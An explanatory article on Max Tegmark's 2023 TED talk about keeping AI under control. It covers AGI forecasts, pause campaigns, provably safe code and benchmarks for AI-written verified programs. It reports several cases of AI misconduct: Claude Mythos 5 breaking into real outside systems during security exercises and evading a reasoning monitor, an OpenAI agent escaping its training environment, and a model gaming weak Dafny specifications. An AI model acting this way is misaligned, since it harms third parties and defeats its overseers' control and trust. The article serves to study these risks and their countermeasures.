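# Max Tegmark's 2023 TED talk "How to keep AI under control"

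## What did Tegmark argue in the talk, and how have its warnings fared?

"How to keep AI under control" is a ten-minute TED talk by Max Tegmark, a physics professor at MIT who also researches artificial intelligence. He is president and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that has worked since 2014 to steer powerful technologies away from large-scale harm. In the talk, he warned that AI as capable as people was coming much sooner than most researchers had expected, and that companies racing past that point could lose control of what they built. He proposed building software that comes with a mathematical proof of its safety.

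Tegmark spoke in San Francisco on 17 October 2023 at TED AI, the first TED conference devoted only to artificial intelligence. Ars Technica's *At TED AI 2023, experts debate whether we’ve created “the new electricity”* (2023) reports the date and his appearance, and the cardiologist Eric Topol, who also spoke there, gives the same date in his own account. TED released the recording as a podcast, *How to keep AI under control* (2023), on 22 December.

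Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches humans at all, or nearly all, cognitive tasks. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than humans at all cognitive tasks. AGI might lead quickly to superintelligence, because AI that does AI research as well as people do could improve itself faster than human researchers could. In his 2018 TED talk, Tegmark called this possibility, known as an "intelligence explosion", controversial.

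### The argument

Tegmark began with that earlier talk, *How to get empowered, not overpowered, by AI*, in which he had drawn human abilities as a landscape. Each place is a task, its height shows how hard the task is for a machine to do at human level, and the sea level marks what machines can already do. The water rises as AI improves, and AGI arrives when it covers all the land. He had also asked for foresight. People invented fire and then the fire extinguisher, he said, but with nuclear weapons or AGI, "learning from mistakes is lousy strategy", according to Amara's subtitles for *After 13.8 billion years*.

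Five years later, Tegmark told his audience that things had gone worse than he had feared, because AI had advanced faster than he predicted and governments had not regulated it. "I never thought governments would let AI get this far without regulation," Ars Technica quotes him as saying.

In 2018 Tegmark had spoken of AGI within decades. Now, in Topol's account, he gave it two or three years "before we get outsmarted". Six weeks before the talk, he and the AI researcher Steve Omohundro had published *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), which cited forecasts from Metaculus, a website that pools many people's predictions. The site's median forecast for AGI had moved from many decades away to 2027 or 2032, depending on the definition of AGI, with superintelligence a few years later.

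Tegmark used findings about Llama-2, a language model from Meta, to answer the objection that language models, the systems behind chatbots, only imitate text and understand nothing. Inside the network, researchers had found a map of the world and a representation of which sentences the model treats as true or false. A representation is a pattern in the network's internal activity from which a researcher can read off, for instance, where a city lies. Tegmark described the findings again that December in *Provably Safe AI* (2023). They count against the view that such models hold no picture of the world at all. They have no bearing on whether a model would ever act against people, and for that part of his argument Tegmark turned to Alan Turing.

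The mathematician Alan Turing predicted in 1951 that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers", and that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control". Tegmark presented this as the default outcome. He explained his reasoning more clearly in an October 2025 interview with The World, *Nobel laureates sound the alarm over artificial superintelligence*. Intelligence gives power, he said, and humans can keep tigers in cages because they are smarter, though weaker. An AI would not need malice to do harm. People drove the West African black rhino extinct without hating rhinos, an example he had already used in 2018. The analogy is incomplete, however, because rhinos did not design humans, whereas people decide how to train an AI and what to connect it to. The main dispute is whether those decisions would still constrain an AI much more intelligent than the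 people who made them.

He then cited warnings from the industry's own leaders. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, had said in January 2023 that the worst case was "lights out for all of us", without giving a probability. According to Video Highlight's *How to Keep AI Under Control*, a summary of the talk, Tegmark also cited an estimate by Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, of a 10 to 25 per cent risk of catastrophe.

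In the December talk, Tegmark argued that the usual safeguard, testing a model for risky behaviour and adding guardrails where the tests find some, is far too weak. He said that "trying is not enough" against a superintelligent adversary, or a person using superintelligence as a weapon, because the defence has to succeed every time. He proposed instead that people write a specification, which states precisely in a formal language what a program must and must not do. A powerful AI would then write the program and a proof that it meets the specification. A small, simple program can check the proof, so nobody has to trust the AI that wrote it.

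Tegmark closed by asking for a pause in the race to superintelligence while work on other AI continues. He compared humanity with AI to Icarus, whose wings worked but who died because he flew too near the sun, and said that most of what people want from AI doesn't require superintelligence. A week later he made the same claim to the US Senate, citing unnamed "experts" who held that existing systems, further refined, could deliver nearly all the benefits so far conceived. Unnamed experts are weak support for such a large claim, and much of the case that a pause would sacrifice little depends on it.

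Earlier that day, the computer scientist Andrew Ng had opened the conference with the opposite view, calling AI "the new electricity" and arguing that it would not wipe out humanity or take people's jobs. Topol regretted that the organisers had not put Ng and Tegmark on stage together.

### AGI forecasts, then and now

The two or three years Tegmark mentioned in the talk ended in October 2026. Superintelligence had not arrived. At the end of November, OpenAI's leaders were still writing about it as something they might decide not to build. If "outsmarted" meant AGI, whether the warning came true depends on how AGI is defined, which is also why Metaculus had two dates. The earlier one, 2027, is now weeks away.

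More recent forecasts fall in or near the same range. Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, told the 2023 conference that he stood by his 2009 forecast of a 50 per cent chance of AGI by 2028. Altman said at a summit in India that early forms of superintelligence could emerge within a couple of years, and that by the end of 2028 data centres might hold more of the world's intellectual capacity than people do (*Altman Sees Superintelligence Arriving in a Couple of Years*, MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, 2026). OpenAI was raising money at the time, which is a reason to discount his forecast somewhat. Tegmark has become less specific. In the October 2025 interview he said that expert forecasts were two, five or ten years, and that AI was still well below human level at certain tasks.

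AI's capabilities by 2026 fit the shorter forecasts for AGI's arrival better than the longer ones. In 2023 Tegmark and Omohundro expected any AGI to be able to hack computers as well as the best human hackers. By September 2026 Anthropic was describing models that had spent 10 to 34 hours at a stretch trying to break into computer systems. OpenAI found a significant increase in cybersecurity capabilities in its safety assessment of GPT-6 Astra, according to Outlook Business.

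The intelligence explosion, once conjecture, is also becoming a research programme. Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI is pursuing "recursive self-improvement", in which AI models design and build their successors with little human help. Some researchers hope that such systems will find new ways to make AI follow human intentions, but many safety experts fear that progress on this would lag while other capabilities accelerate. Tegmark's description of the pace of AI development has therefore held up fairly well, although the shortest timeline he gave was too short for superintelligence.

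### Loss of control in 2026

In 2023 concerns about losing control over AI rested mostly on argument, but there are now cases to examine. In September 2026 Anthropic (2026) published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into outside organisations' real systems. All four happened during security exercises in which a model had to find a hidden piece of information on a target machine. The model's instructions described the exercise as a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The models were also running without the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic builds into its released products.

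Anthropic at first described three of the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models' written reasoning regularly referred to the internet as simulated, but it later withdrew that reading. In the most serious case, the model Claude Mythos 5 placed malicious software in a public repository and then entered a security company's database. Researchers restarted the model from points during the incident and edited the evidence it saw to make it clearer that the systems were real. This made little difference to its actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic diagnosed recklessness in pursuit of the task and "biased reasoning", a selective reading of the evidence that favoured carrying on. In a simulated version of such an exercise, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent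 for two newer models.

The software did unwanted damage in places its operators did not know it could reach. This was a loss of control in a narrow sense, but far from what Turing predicted. Each model worked alone on the exercise its testers had set, and Anthropic found no goals beyond the task, no coordination between agents and no attempt to evade oversight. Anthropic was judging its own products, though it has also given METR, an outside evaluation group, wide access for an independent investigation.

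The episode strengthens Tegmark's complaint about testing. Anthropic's checks before release had not warned of misbehaviour this severe, because no one had thought to try an exercise that gave mixed signals about what was real and had no legitimate solution. One kind of monitor, which reads a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or extreme recklessness, would have missed the Mythos 5 case because the model's reasoning led the monitor, too, to treat the surroundings as simulated. Some countermeasures, however, are ordinary engineering and require no proofs. Anthropic believes that cutting the test environment off from the internet, as intended, would have prevented all four incidents, and that its new live monitors reliably catch such behaviour.

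### The call for a pause and its later history

Tegmark ended the talk with a demand that the Future of Life Institute had made seven months earlier. Its open letter of March 2023 called for a six-month pause in training any system more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. More than 30,000 people signed it. In a press interview archived by Nexa, Tegmark said that many executives privately wanted a pause but were stuck in a race to the bottom, so that "no company can pause alone". He still considered the letter a success because it drew political attention.

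Tegmark also argued in Washington that if no company can stop alone, the government has to make them all stop. In his written statement to the Senate, *AI Insight Forum* (2023), dated 24 October, a week after the talk, he asked for independent audits and licences before anyone deploys a highly capable general-purpose system, with the burden of proof on the developer. Superintelligence would not be licensed until there were sufficient protocols to keep it in check. He defined superintelligence as AI that humans "by definition" cannot understand or effectively control. That is hard to reconcile with his paper of the month before, in which he and Omohundro argued that proofs could constrain an AI however intelligent it became. If the definition in his Senate statement is right, no proof could qualify a superintelligent system for a licence.

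In December Tegmark restated the demand in a way that avoids the problem, saying that AGI without "quantitative safety bounds" should be illegal, just as it is illegal to sell a drug without figures for its side effects. Such a bound could be a probability, which asks for less than a proof. He has since repeated the drug comparison at a technology conference covered in Nextgov's *‘Team Human’ vs. AI* (2024) and at the World Economic Forum, according to Digital Watch's *Town Hall* (2026). The comparison works well as an argument about who should carry the burden of proof, but is less useful as a guide to method, because a drug company can count side effects in a sample of patients, while the risk of human extinction can't be measured in a trial.

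The largest campaign came on 22 October 2025, when the institute called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus" that it would be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in" (Bloomberg Government, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). The signatories ranged from the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton to the political strategist Steve Bannon, and the Center for AI Safety later put their number at over 50,000. Tegmark said that experts wanted to "ban" superintelligence, but the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who also signed, said the statement was not a ban in the usual sense, only a requirement for adequate safety measures. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that such a statement need not ask for a specific policy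 in the short term.

Tegmark also claimed that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". The institute's own poll, summarised in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), does not support that. It found that 5 per cent backed the status quo of unregulated development, while the other 95 per cent held some other view or none. A clear majority, 64 per cent, wanted no superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, which is the poll result closest to the statement's demand.

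One serious argument against a pause is that it would fail. OpenAI wrote in May 2023 that superintelligence would be difficult to stop because it was "inherently part of the technological path we are on". Tegmark's counterexample is human cloning, which society stigmatised and then banned even though it promised large profits. But no government saw cloning as the key to military or economic power, and no industry had already spent fortunes on it. Another serious argument is that a pause would delay any benefits of the technology, including the help more capable AI might give to safety research.

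Another objection is that a country that stops may hand the lead to one that does not, such as China. On the podcast Lever Time, Tegmark replied that nobody will care whose AI it was if it gets out of control and wipes everyone out. His reply is sound if superintelligence is likely to escape control no matter who builds it. But someone who thinks a careful developer could keep control has good reason to want that developer to get there first. Company heads have told Tegmark much the same in private, saying that superintelligence is going to happen anyway and that only they can do it safely.

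By 2026, some people who think superintelligence is inevitable had begun to argue for delaying it. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July that the AI Futures Project, a research non-profit, had proposed holding it off until 2040 because the group believes people can slow its development but not prevent it. Anthropic, in its account of the four incidents, supported a coordinated and verifiable way of pacing the most advanced AI. In September, OpenAI paused alone, and stopped training and testing its most capable models after an agent escaped its closed training environment. OpenAI said the pause came "at a real competitive cost".

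On 30 November 2026 Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve, and a company would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each one. They suggested perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, as a common measure. They wrote that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future. In 2023 The Decoder reported that the two men and a colleague had justified building superintelligence despite the risks. They now also concede much of Turing's point, writing that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*).

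This plan puts the burden of proof on the developer, as Tegmark wanted. But as Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, the two men do not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respect it, or what would happen to a company that did not. Tegmark's Senate statement had at least named a federal authority as the checker and the refusal of a licence as the penalty.

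## How is software supposed to come with a proof that it is safe?

The federal authority in Tegmark's Senate statement would have had to judge the safety of each system itself. In his technical proposal, a small computer program does most of that work by checking proofs.

### Specifications, proofs and checkers

Programmers usually look for bugs by testing, which means running a program on sample inputs and checking the results. *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg et al., 2025), which Tegmark co-wrote, points out that testing can typically show that a program has bugs but not that it has none, because there are too many inputs to try. A security hole in Bash, a basic component of Unix operating systems, went undiscovered for 25 years. Even a program that only adds two 64-digit binary numbers has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible pairs of inputs. Testing them all at a billion pairs a second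 would take around 10²² years.

Formal verification covers every input at once by reasoning about the program instead of running it. It starts from a specification, which consists mainly of preconditions, which state what the program may assume about its input, and postconditions, which state what must be true of its output. For a program that sorts a list, the postconditions are that the output is in order and that it contains exactly the same items as the input. Without the second requirement, a program that always returned an empty list would pass.

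A formal proof is a list of steps, each of which is either an accepted starting point or follows from earlier steps by a fixed rule. A proof checker tests each step in turn, which takes no insight or judgement. Tegmark and Omohundro cite a checker of only 300 lines of Python for Metamath, a language for writing formal mathematics. Its running time grows in proportion to the length of the proof.

By 2000, engineers were already routinely using automated provers to check chip designs and critical software, and people have since proved properties of an entire operating-system core, seL4. But the seL4 proof took what Tegmark and Omohundro call "gargantuan effort", and most software has no such proof because verifying a program takes far more human labour than writing it. Tegmark's proposal relies on AI being able to do that labour.

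### Letting an AI write the program and the proof

In the simplest version of the plan, the AI writes the program and the proof from a person's specification, and the person runs the proof checker. If every step is valid and the proof concludes that this program meets this specification, the program is ready to use. Otherwise, the person rejects it.

The program and the proof may both be too long for anyone to read. In December 2023 Tegmark compared finding a proof to finding a needle in a haystack, which is much harder than confirming that what you found is a needle. A proof is a string of symbols, so the number of candidates grows exponentially with its length. With a two-symbol alphabet there are about a trillion strings of 40 symbols, but checking one means reading only 40 symbols. An AI can shorten the search if it can find two 20-symbol halves separately, which leaves about two million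 candidates to consider. Tegmark and Omohundro expect language models to be good at splitting problems up this way, because programmers already build large programs out of small parts and usually have an informal argument for why each part works.

The AI doesn't have to be trustworthy, because any false proof it submits will contain an invalid step, which the checker will find. Greater intelligence wouldn't help the AI deceive the checker, because the step would still be invalid.

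It follows from Turing's work in 1936 that no method can settle, for every possible program, whether it will ever stop running, let alone whether it is safe. This limits verification less than one might expect, because the AI needs to find just one program that does the task and that it can prove correct. If the proof turns out to be difficult, the AI can change the program, as Bursuc and colleagues let their language models do.

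However, the AI must not be able to tamper with the specification or the checker. Verification languages have commands that make the checker accept a statement without proof. Programmers use these commands as placeholders in unfinished work, and Bursuc and colleagues had to screen their models' answers for them. Tegmark and Omohundro would not let an AI write the checker, but they do want AGI to help people make the specification complete. That is a weak point in the design, because a checker cannot verify that a specification captures what people want.

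Users also have to trust more than the 300 lines of Python in the proof checker. A proof about a program relies on a formal description of what each instruction in its programming language does, and if that description is wrong, a valid proof may not apply to how the program actually runs. Dafny, the programming language and verifier Tegmark used in his talk's demonstration, relies on an automated solver far larger than the Metamath checker. Still, people can examine these tools and reuse them for years, whereas they would have to examine every new AI-written program from scratch.

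### Extracting a program from a trained network

An AI may be able to do a task but not write a program for it, much as people can recognise a face but not explain how. For such cases Tegmark suggested training one AI to do the task and then using another, "like an AI neuroscientist", to extract what the first had learned, according to the transcript on Kekenet, a site for Chinese learners of English. The result would be ordinary code, which is easier to verify. This approach would automate mechanistic interpretability, the study of a trained neural network's internals to find out which algorithms and knowledge it contains. Researchers in this field have an advantage over neuroscientists because they can read the activity of every artificial neuron and the strength of every connection.

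The idea rests on the premise that neural networks are much better than conventional programs at learning, but not necessarily at running what has been learned. Training changes a network's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, in small steps, using calculus to find changes that will reduce its errors. This method does not work for searching through possible Python programs, since changing one character can break a program completely. Once training is over, though, a network is only one way of organising a large parallel computation. Tegmark and Omohundro argue that conventional software using the same algorithm could run just as efficiently, and perhaps more so.

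This is plausible for a task with a short algorithm behind it. It is much less certain for a language model, whose abilities may consist of a vast number of small learned associations. A program that reproduced them all could be as hard to verify as the network itself. Tegmark answered in December 2023 that most of a large model's trillion or so parameters store facts, which researchers could move into a database, leaving a small set of algorithms to verify. He offered this as a prediction, without measurements.

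In a talk in November 2025, Tegmark conjectured that the more intelligent a network is, the larger the share of its knowledge it can turn into code. He said that cats can't code at all and that people can write down a modest fraction of what they know. If he is right, the method will work best on networks close to superintelligence. In 2023, he and Omohundro had regarded a similar possibility as a problem. An AI might have to reach AGI before it could convert all its own knowledge into code, and some researchers think that would be too late. Their alternative was to have a separate AI study the network.

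### The talk's example: binary addition

Tegmark's demonstration used the binary version of the addition method that children learn at school. He and his colleagues trained a small neural network to add, used their own tool to turn it into a Python program, and proved in Dafny that the program adds any two numbers correctly. Michaud, Liao and colleagues published the work in *Opening the AI black box* (2024), four months after the talk. The training and the conversion to Python were automatic, but the researchers did the Dafny verification by hand.

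Binary numbers use only the digits 0 and 1, and each place is worth twice the one to its right, so 110 means 4 + 2 + 0, or 6. A specification for addition first has to define the value of a row of digits. Bursuc and colleagues, who used the same task in their own tests, define an empty row as worth 0 and any other row as worth the digit in its lowest place plus twice the value of the rest. The precondition is that every input digit is 0 or 1. The postcondition is that every output digit is 0 or 1 and that the output's value equals the sum of the inputs' values.

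The program works from right to left, starting with a carry of 0. At each place it adds the two digits and the carry, which gives a total between 0 and 3. It writes 1 if the total is odd and 0 if it is even, and it carries 1 to the next place if the total is 2 or more. When the digits run out, it writes the last carry at the front.

To prove that this always works, one needs a statement that remains true however many digits the program has processed. Let Aᵢ, Bᵢ and Sᵢ be the values of the lowest i digits of the two inputs and the output, and let cᵢ be the carry at that point. The statement is:

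Aᵢ + Bᵢ = Sᵢ + cᵢ × 2ⁱ

In words, the part of the sum that the program has dealt with so far equals what it has written down plus what it is carrying. At the start all four quantities are 0, so the statement is true. Now suppose that it is true after i digits, and call the next two input digits a and b and the next output digit s. The program's rule for writing and carrying guarantees that

a + b + cᵢ = s + 2 × cᵢ₊₁

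because the possible totals 0, 1, 2 and 3 give a written digit and carry of 0 and 0, 1 and 0, 0 and 1, and 1 and 1. The new digits are worth 2ⁱ each, so:

Aᵢ₊₁ + Bᵢ₊₁ = Aᵢ + Bᵢ + (a + b) × 2ⁱ

= Sᵢ + (a + b + cᵢ) × 2ⁱ

= Sᵢ + s × 2ⁱ + cᵢ₊₁ × 2ⁱ⁺¹

= Sᵢ₊₁ + cᵢ₊₁ × 2ⁱ⁺¹

The statement is therefore still true after one more digit, and repeating this argument shows that it is true after any number of digits. This is called induction. Once the program has processed all n digits, the sum of the inputs is Sₙ + cₙ × 2ⁿ, and writing the last carry at the front gives the output that value.

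For 6 + 3, the inputs are 110 and 011:

| Digits processed (i) | Aᵢ | Bᵢ | Output so far | Sᵢ | Carry cᵢ | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | none | 0 | 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 + 0 × 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 + 1 = 1 + 0 × 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 01 | 1 | 1 | 2 + 3 = 1 + 1 × 4 |
| 3 | 6 | 3 | 001 | 1 | 1 | 6 + 3 = 1 + 1 × 8 |

Writing the last carry in front of 001 gives 1001, which is 9.

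The Python program that Michaud and colleagues print takes ten digits from each input and returns ten digits, without the last carry. By the specification above, it is wrong whenever the answer needs an eleventh digit. For example, it returns 0 for 1023 + 1. A few tests with small numbers would miss this error, but an attempt to prove the program correct would fail at the missing carry. Adding a zero at the front of both inputs fixes the problem.

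Johannes Mayer (2023), in *Thoughts on Max Tegmark's AI verification*, asked how anyone could prove the extracted program correct without already having the add function. In one sense they can't, because the specification contains a plus sign. But that plus sign stands for addition of whole numbers, which mathematicians define without mentioning digits: adding 0 changes nothing, and adding the number after y gives the number after the result of adding y. The program only manipulates rows of digits, and the proof shows that the digits it produces represent the sum given by that definition.

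Mayer gave much the same answer himself, saying that one must know exactly which properties a correct program needs. He expected a specification to be much shorter than its program on average, but warned that people who write one often end up rewriting the program by accident. Bursuc and colleagues found that the specifications in some existing verification tests repeated the algorithm in this way. Sorting is a better example than addition of what a specification can save, because a program for addition is already so short. The two conditions for sorting, that the output is in order and has the same items, do not describe how to sort, and they cover every sorting method, however intricate.

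### Hardware that refuses unproved code

In their September 2023 paper, Tegmark and Omohundro proposed building proof checks into machines, because a proof protects nobody if people can run software that doesn't have one. They started from proof-carrying code, which the computer scientist George Necula introduced in his 1998 thesis. The supplier delivers a program with a proof, and the receiving computer checks the proof before running the program, so the user doesn't need to trust the supplier. Early uses covered modest properties such as type safety, which rules out errors like treating a piece of text as a number. Tegmark and Omohundro think the same method could enforce far more demanding specifications if AI finds the proofs. The checks need not slow computers down much, because an operating system could record which programs it had already checked.

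They call devices that provably meet a formal specification "provably compliant hardware". Their examples include a lock that opens only with the correct key, a plane that won't fly into buildings, and a GPU, the type of chip that runs most AI, that won't run code without a proof. They compare such a chip's rules to laws of physics, saying software could no more break them than a machine could run for ever without energy. In the talk, Tegmark said that with checkers in all computers, "it just becomes impossible to run very unsafe code".

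Provable contracts apply the same idea to physical actions. They are secure hardware that permits an action only after checking that it complies with a formal rule. Tegmark and Omohundro based the idea on smart contracts, which are blockchain programs that carry out a transaction when set conditions are met, and extended it to drones, robots, factories and machines that make DNA. A device under a provable contract would be unable to break it, so enforcement wouldn't depend on the threat of a court case, as it does with an ordinary contract. People wouldn't need to understand how the AI giving the orders works, as long as it supplied a proof that each action was safe.

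People also need a way to change the rules, so the paper proposes provable meta-contracts, which control how people create and update other contracts. One might set out a voting procedure, another might require contracts to obey local law, and one at the top might encode basic human values. A voting procedure is easy to define formally, but nobody has managed to formally define basic human values.

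Some of the rules they suggest for chips are much simpler. A chip could be built to work only in certain places, or only while it receives a steady supply of digital tokens, an idea they credit to the physicist Anthony Aguirre. A regulator could issue the tokens to approved projects and shut down an AI system by withholding them. A chip could enforce these rules without analyzing the program it runs, so they would work on neural networks too.

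They would also give the regulator enormous power. Tegmark and Omohundro warn that an AGI could persuade, bribe or blackmail small groups of people who control dangerous technology, and whoever issued the tokens would be one of those groups. A meta-contract could require many people to agree before anyone cut off the supply, but it would not settle who those people should be. Omohundro discussed the risk of totalitarianism in an interview about the paper, the Future of Life Institute's *Steve Omohundro on Provably Safe AGI* (2023).

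All of these devices would have to withstand physical attack. Some of the technology already exists. Apple's chips keep cryptographic keys in a protected area, and some devices erase their keys when sensors detect tampering. A full guarantee would need a proof that a device can detect every physically possible attack, and Tegmark and Omohundro list finding one as a problem for future research. They mention an attack in which someone hides a tiny capacitor in a chip during manufacture. A rare instruction charges the capacitor, which eventually opens a back door. A proof about the chip's design would not rule this out, because the capacitor is not in the design.

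The paper sets out three steps towards a safe system:

1. Use AI to discover algorithms and knowledge.
2. Use AI to turn them into proof-carrying code.
3. Create a global industry standard for hardware and operating systems that run only code with a proof, and make the specification stricter where the risk is greater.

Nuclear weapons and laboratories that handle dangerous organisms would come first. The GPUs that run advanced AI would follow, along with the factories and supply chains behind them. Controlling these could also slow AI development.

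Tegmark and Omohundro expect, in what they call a controversial view, that the powerful systems people eventually deploy "will generally not be neural networks". Neural networks would help discover algorithms, programs and proofs, but their own workings look too messy to verify. Today's leading AI models are all neural networks, so if the standard required proofs about an AI system's own behavior, compliant chips would not run these models until someone had rewritten them as verified code.

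## How well can AI write and prove such software?

Nobody has yet rewritten a leading AI model as verified code. Tegmark's group has extracted programs from small networks that do little more than add binary numbers. Progress has been faster on his other route, in which a language model writes both the program and the proof.

### Extracting programs from networks

The addition program in Tegmark's talk came from a method called MIPS, short for mechanistic-interpretability-based program synthesis. In February 2024 Michaud and colleagues reported how it did on 62 small tasks, each of which turns one or two lists of 10 or 20 whole numbers into a new list. For each task they trained a recurrent neural network, which reads its input one item at a time and keeps a hidden state, a set of numbers that serves as its memory. Two functions define such a network:

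hᵢ = f(hᵢ₋₁, xᵢ)

yᵢ = g(hᵢ)

Here xᵢ is the input at step i, hᵢ is the hidden state after the network processes it, and yᵢ is the output. MIPS searches for the smallest network that makes no mistakes on test examples, then simplifies its parameters without reducing its accuracy.

When a network has learned an exact algorithm, its hidden states often gather in a few tight clusters, though in principle they could take any value. For binary addition there are four clusters, because the network needs to store only two bits, the output digit and the carry. When a network stores whole numbers, MIPS works out the scale from the gaps between states. If the states are 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7, every gap is a multiple of 1.5, so the states are 1.5 × k + 0.2, where k is the stored number: 1, 2, 4 or 5.

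Once MIPS has labelled the states, it can replace the network with a finite state machine, which is a fixed set of states and a table giving the next state and the output for each input. It then searches for short formulas that reproduce the table and puts them into a Python loop.

MIPS solved 32 of the 62 tasks. GPT-4 Turbo, OpenAI's newest model at the time, solved 30, but failed 13 of the tasks that MIPS solved. The comparison is now outdated. Even then, Michaud and colleagues stressed that their test could never show that MIPS was better than a language model, because language models could already write far more complicated programs than the tasks required. They had also dropped every task that their networks failed to learn perfectly, so the score measures only extraction.

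MIPS would need big changes to work on larger networks. To label clusters that stand for b bits, it tries all (2ᵇ)! ways of matching clusters to bits, which is 24 ways for two bits, 40,320 for three and about 2 × 10¹³ for four. A cleverer search might avoid trying them all, but the method would still depend on the network's memory falling into separate, countable states. There is little reason to expect that of a model that handles ordinary language.

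When Tegmark presented his programme in November 2025, he still wanted to extract what neural networks learn, but all the results he reported were about language models writing or proving code. Interpretability researchers elsewhere have also scaled back their goals. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that a complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, and that his team would concentrate on safety work that could produce benefits within 18 months. He reported more success in translating a model's internal activity into text. Anthropic already uses tools that do this to monitor its models, though the team does not think them reliable enough to be a primary safeguard.

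A person can learn from a text description that a model is planning something, but can't run the description as a program or prove a theorem about it. MIPS could produce working code because its table covered everything the small network did. A program built from a partial account would lack whatever the researchers had failed to explain.

### Writing verified code directly

Proving existing code correct is the easier part of the task. DafnyBench, a set of 782 Dafny programs, tests this by removing the hints that the verifier needs and asking a model to put them back. In June 2024 the best model, Claude 3 Opus, succeeded on 68 per cent. By September 2025 Bursuc and colleagues had measured 89 per cent for Claude Opus 4.1. The 96 per cent that Tegmark quotes counts a program as proved if any of several models proved it.

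Their main subject was vericoding, in which an AI gets only a formal specification and has to write both the program and the proof. They collected 12,504 specifications in Dafny, Verus (which verifies Rust programs) and Lean (which mathematicians also use to write and check proofs). They gave the tasks to nine language models with no special training. A model usually had five attempts and received the checker's error messages after each failure. Most tasks need fewer than 100 lines of code.

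| Language | Best single model | Solved by at least one of nine models | Large-number arithmetic, at least one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 67.5% | 82.2% | 48.4% |
| Verus | 30.9% | 44.3% | 4.8% |
| Lean | 17.9% | 26.8% | 12.9% |

The usually quoted figures of 82, 44 and 27 per cent combine the results of all nine models. Each model on its own did noticeably worse.

The gaps between the languages are weak evidence of which is best for the purpose. In Dafny, a model supplies hints, such as a fact that stays true on every pass through a loop, and an automated solver does the rest of the proof. In Lean, the model must write much more of the proof itself. Verus also uses a solver, but it checks Rust code, and Rust stores numbers in a fixed amount of space, so a proof must also rule out results too large to fit. The models' training data also contained less Verus code, and most of the Lean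 in it was mathematics.

The tasks differed as well. Bursuc and colleagues used language models to translate many specifications from one language to another, and some translations lost part of the original meaning. In a sample of tasks that models had solved, about 9 per cent of the specifications were too weak and another 15 per cent were poor translations.

The Lean scores went out of date within months. In *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*, a master's thesis that Tegmark supervised, Yao (2026) reused 423 of the Lean tasks. Under nearly the original rules, with its reasoning mode off, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 solved 24.6 per cent, hardly more than GPT-5's earlier 22.5 per cent. Yao then let the model reason before answering, see its earlier attempts and search Lean's library of proved mathematics. With ten calls per task, counting searches as well as attempts, it solved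 60.3 per cent, at an estimated cost by Yao of about 15 cents a task. With 50 calls, it solved 95.0 per cent. Much of the apparent weakness had come from the way the original test was run.

Lean may be no harder for AI than Verus. In *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*, Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues (2026) started from 1,007 competition problems in Rust. The best model had found a Verus proof on its first attempt for only 13.95 per cent of them. The researchers restated the programs and specifications in Lean and had AI agents attempt the proofs. On a sample of ten, every current leading model proved nearly all of them. The sample is small, and an agent can try repeatedly while the Verus figure counts only first attempts, but the result fits Yao's finding that the set-up matters a great deal.

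### Specification hacking

A proof guarantees only what the specification states. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (Tan, 2026), another master's thesis from Tegmark's group, describes training a small language model to write Dafny by trial and error. The model wrote eight answers to each task, and training made the higher-scoring ones more likely. An answer scored 1 if Dafny verified it, 0.1 if it compiled but did not verify, and 0 otherwise. Answers that altered the specification or made Dafny skip a proof also scored 0.

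The average score on tasks kept out of training rose from 2.2 to 58.1 per cent of the maximum. Tan read some of the answers and found that part of the improvement came from specification hacking, which means satisfying a weak specification without doing what its author intended. For example, the specification for one task, Cowbell Packing, required only that the result not be negative. The model wrote a program that always returned 0, and Dafny correctly accepted it. Tan checked only a handful of tasks this way, so nobody knows how much of the gain came from specification hacking.

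Another of Tan's examples is less worrying. The specification for a task about the area of a farm contained the formula for the answer, a × b − a − b + 1, and the model used it. This spoils the task as an exercise in working out algorithms, but the program still gives the correct area.

Tan then used a stronger language model to remove specifications that were unfaithful to the original problem, gave too much away or were too easy, which left 1,149 of 2,334 tasks. By the end of training, the small model scored 9.7 per cent on these. A second experiment reached a pass rate of 31.1 per cent, but it used a model about four times the size and allowed up to four attempts with Dafny's error messages. The larger model scored 5.4 per cent before training, which is a fairer baseline for judging what training achieved. Training mainly improved the model's first drafts, as 87 of the 90 successes that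 Tan logged on the held-out tasks came on the first attempt.

The Cowbell Packing specification was an automatic translation of a plain-English puzzle, but people make similar mistakes when they write specifications. In *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier*, Feng, Kurin and colleagues (2026) found that roughly 10 per cent of the reference specifications in two respected Lean test sets were defective.

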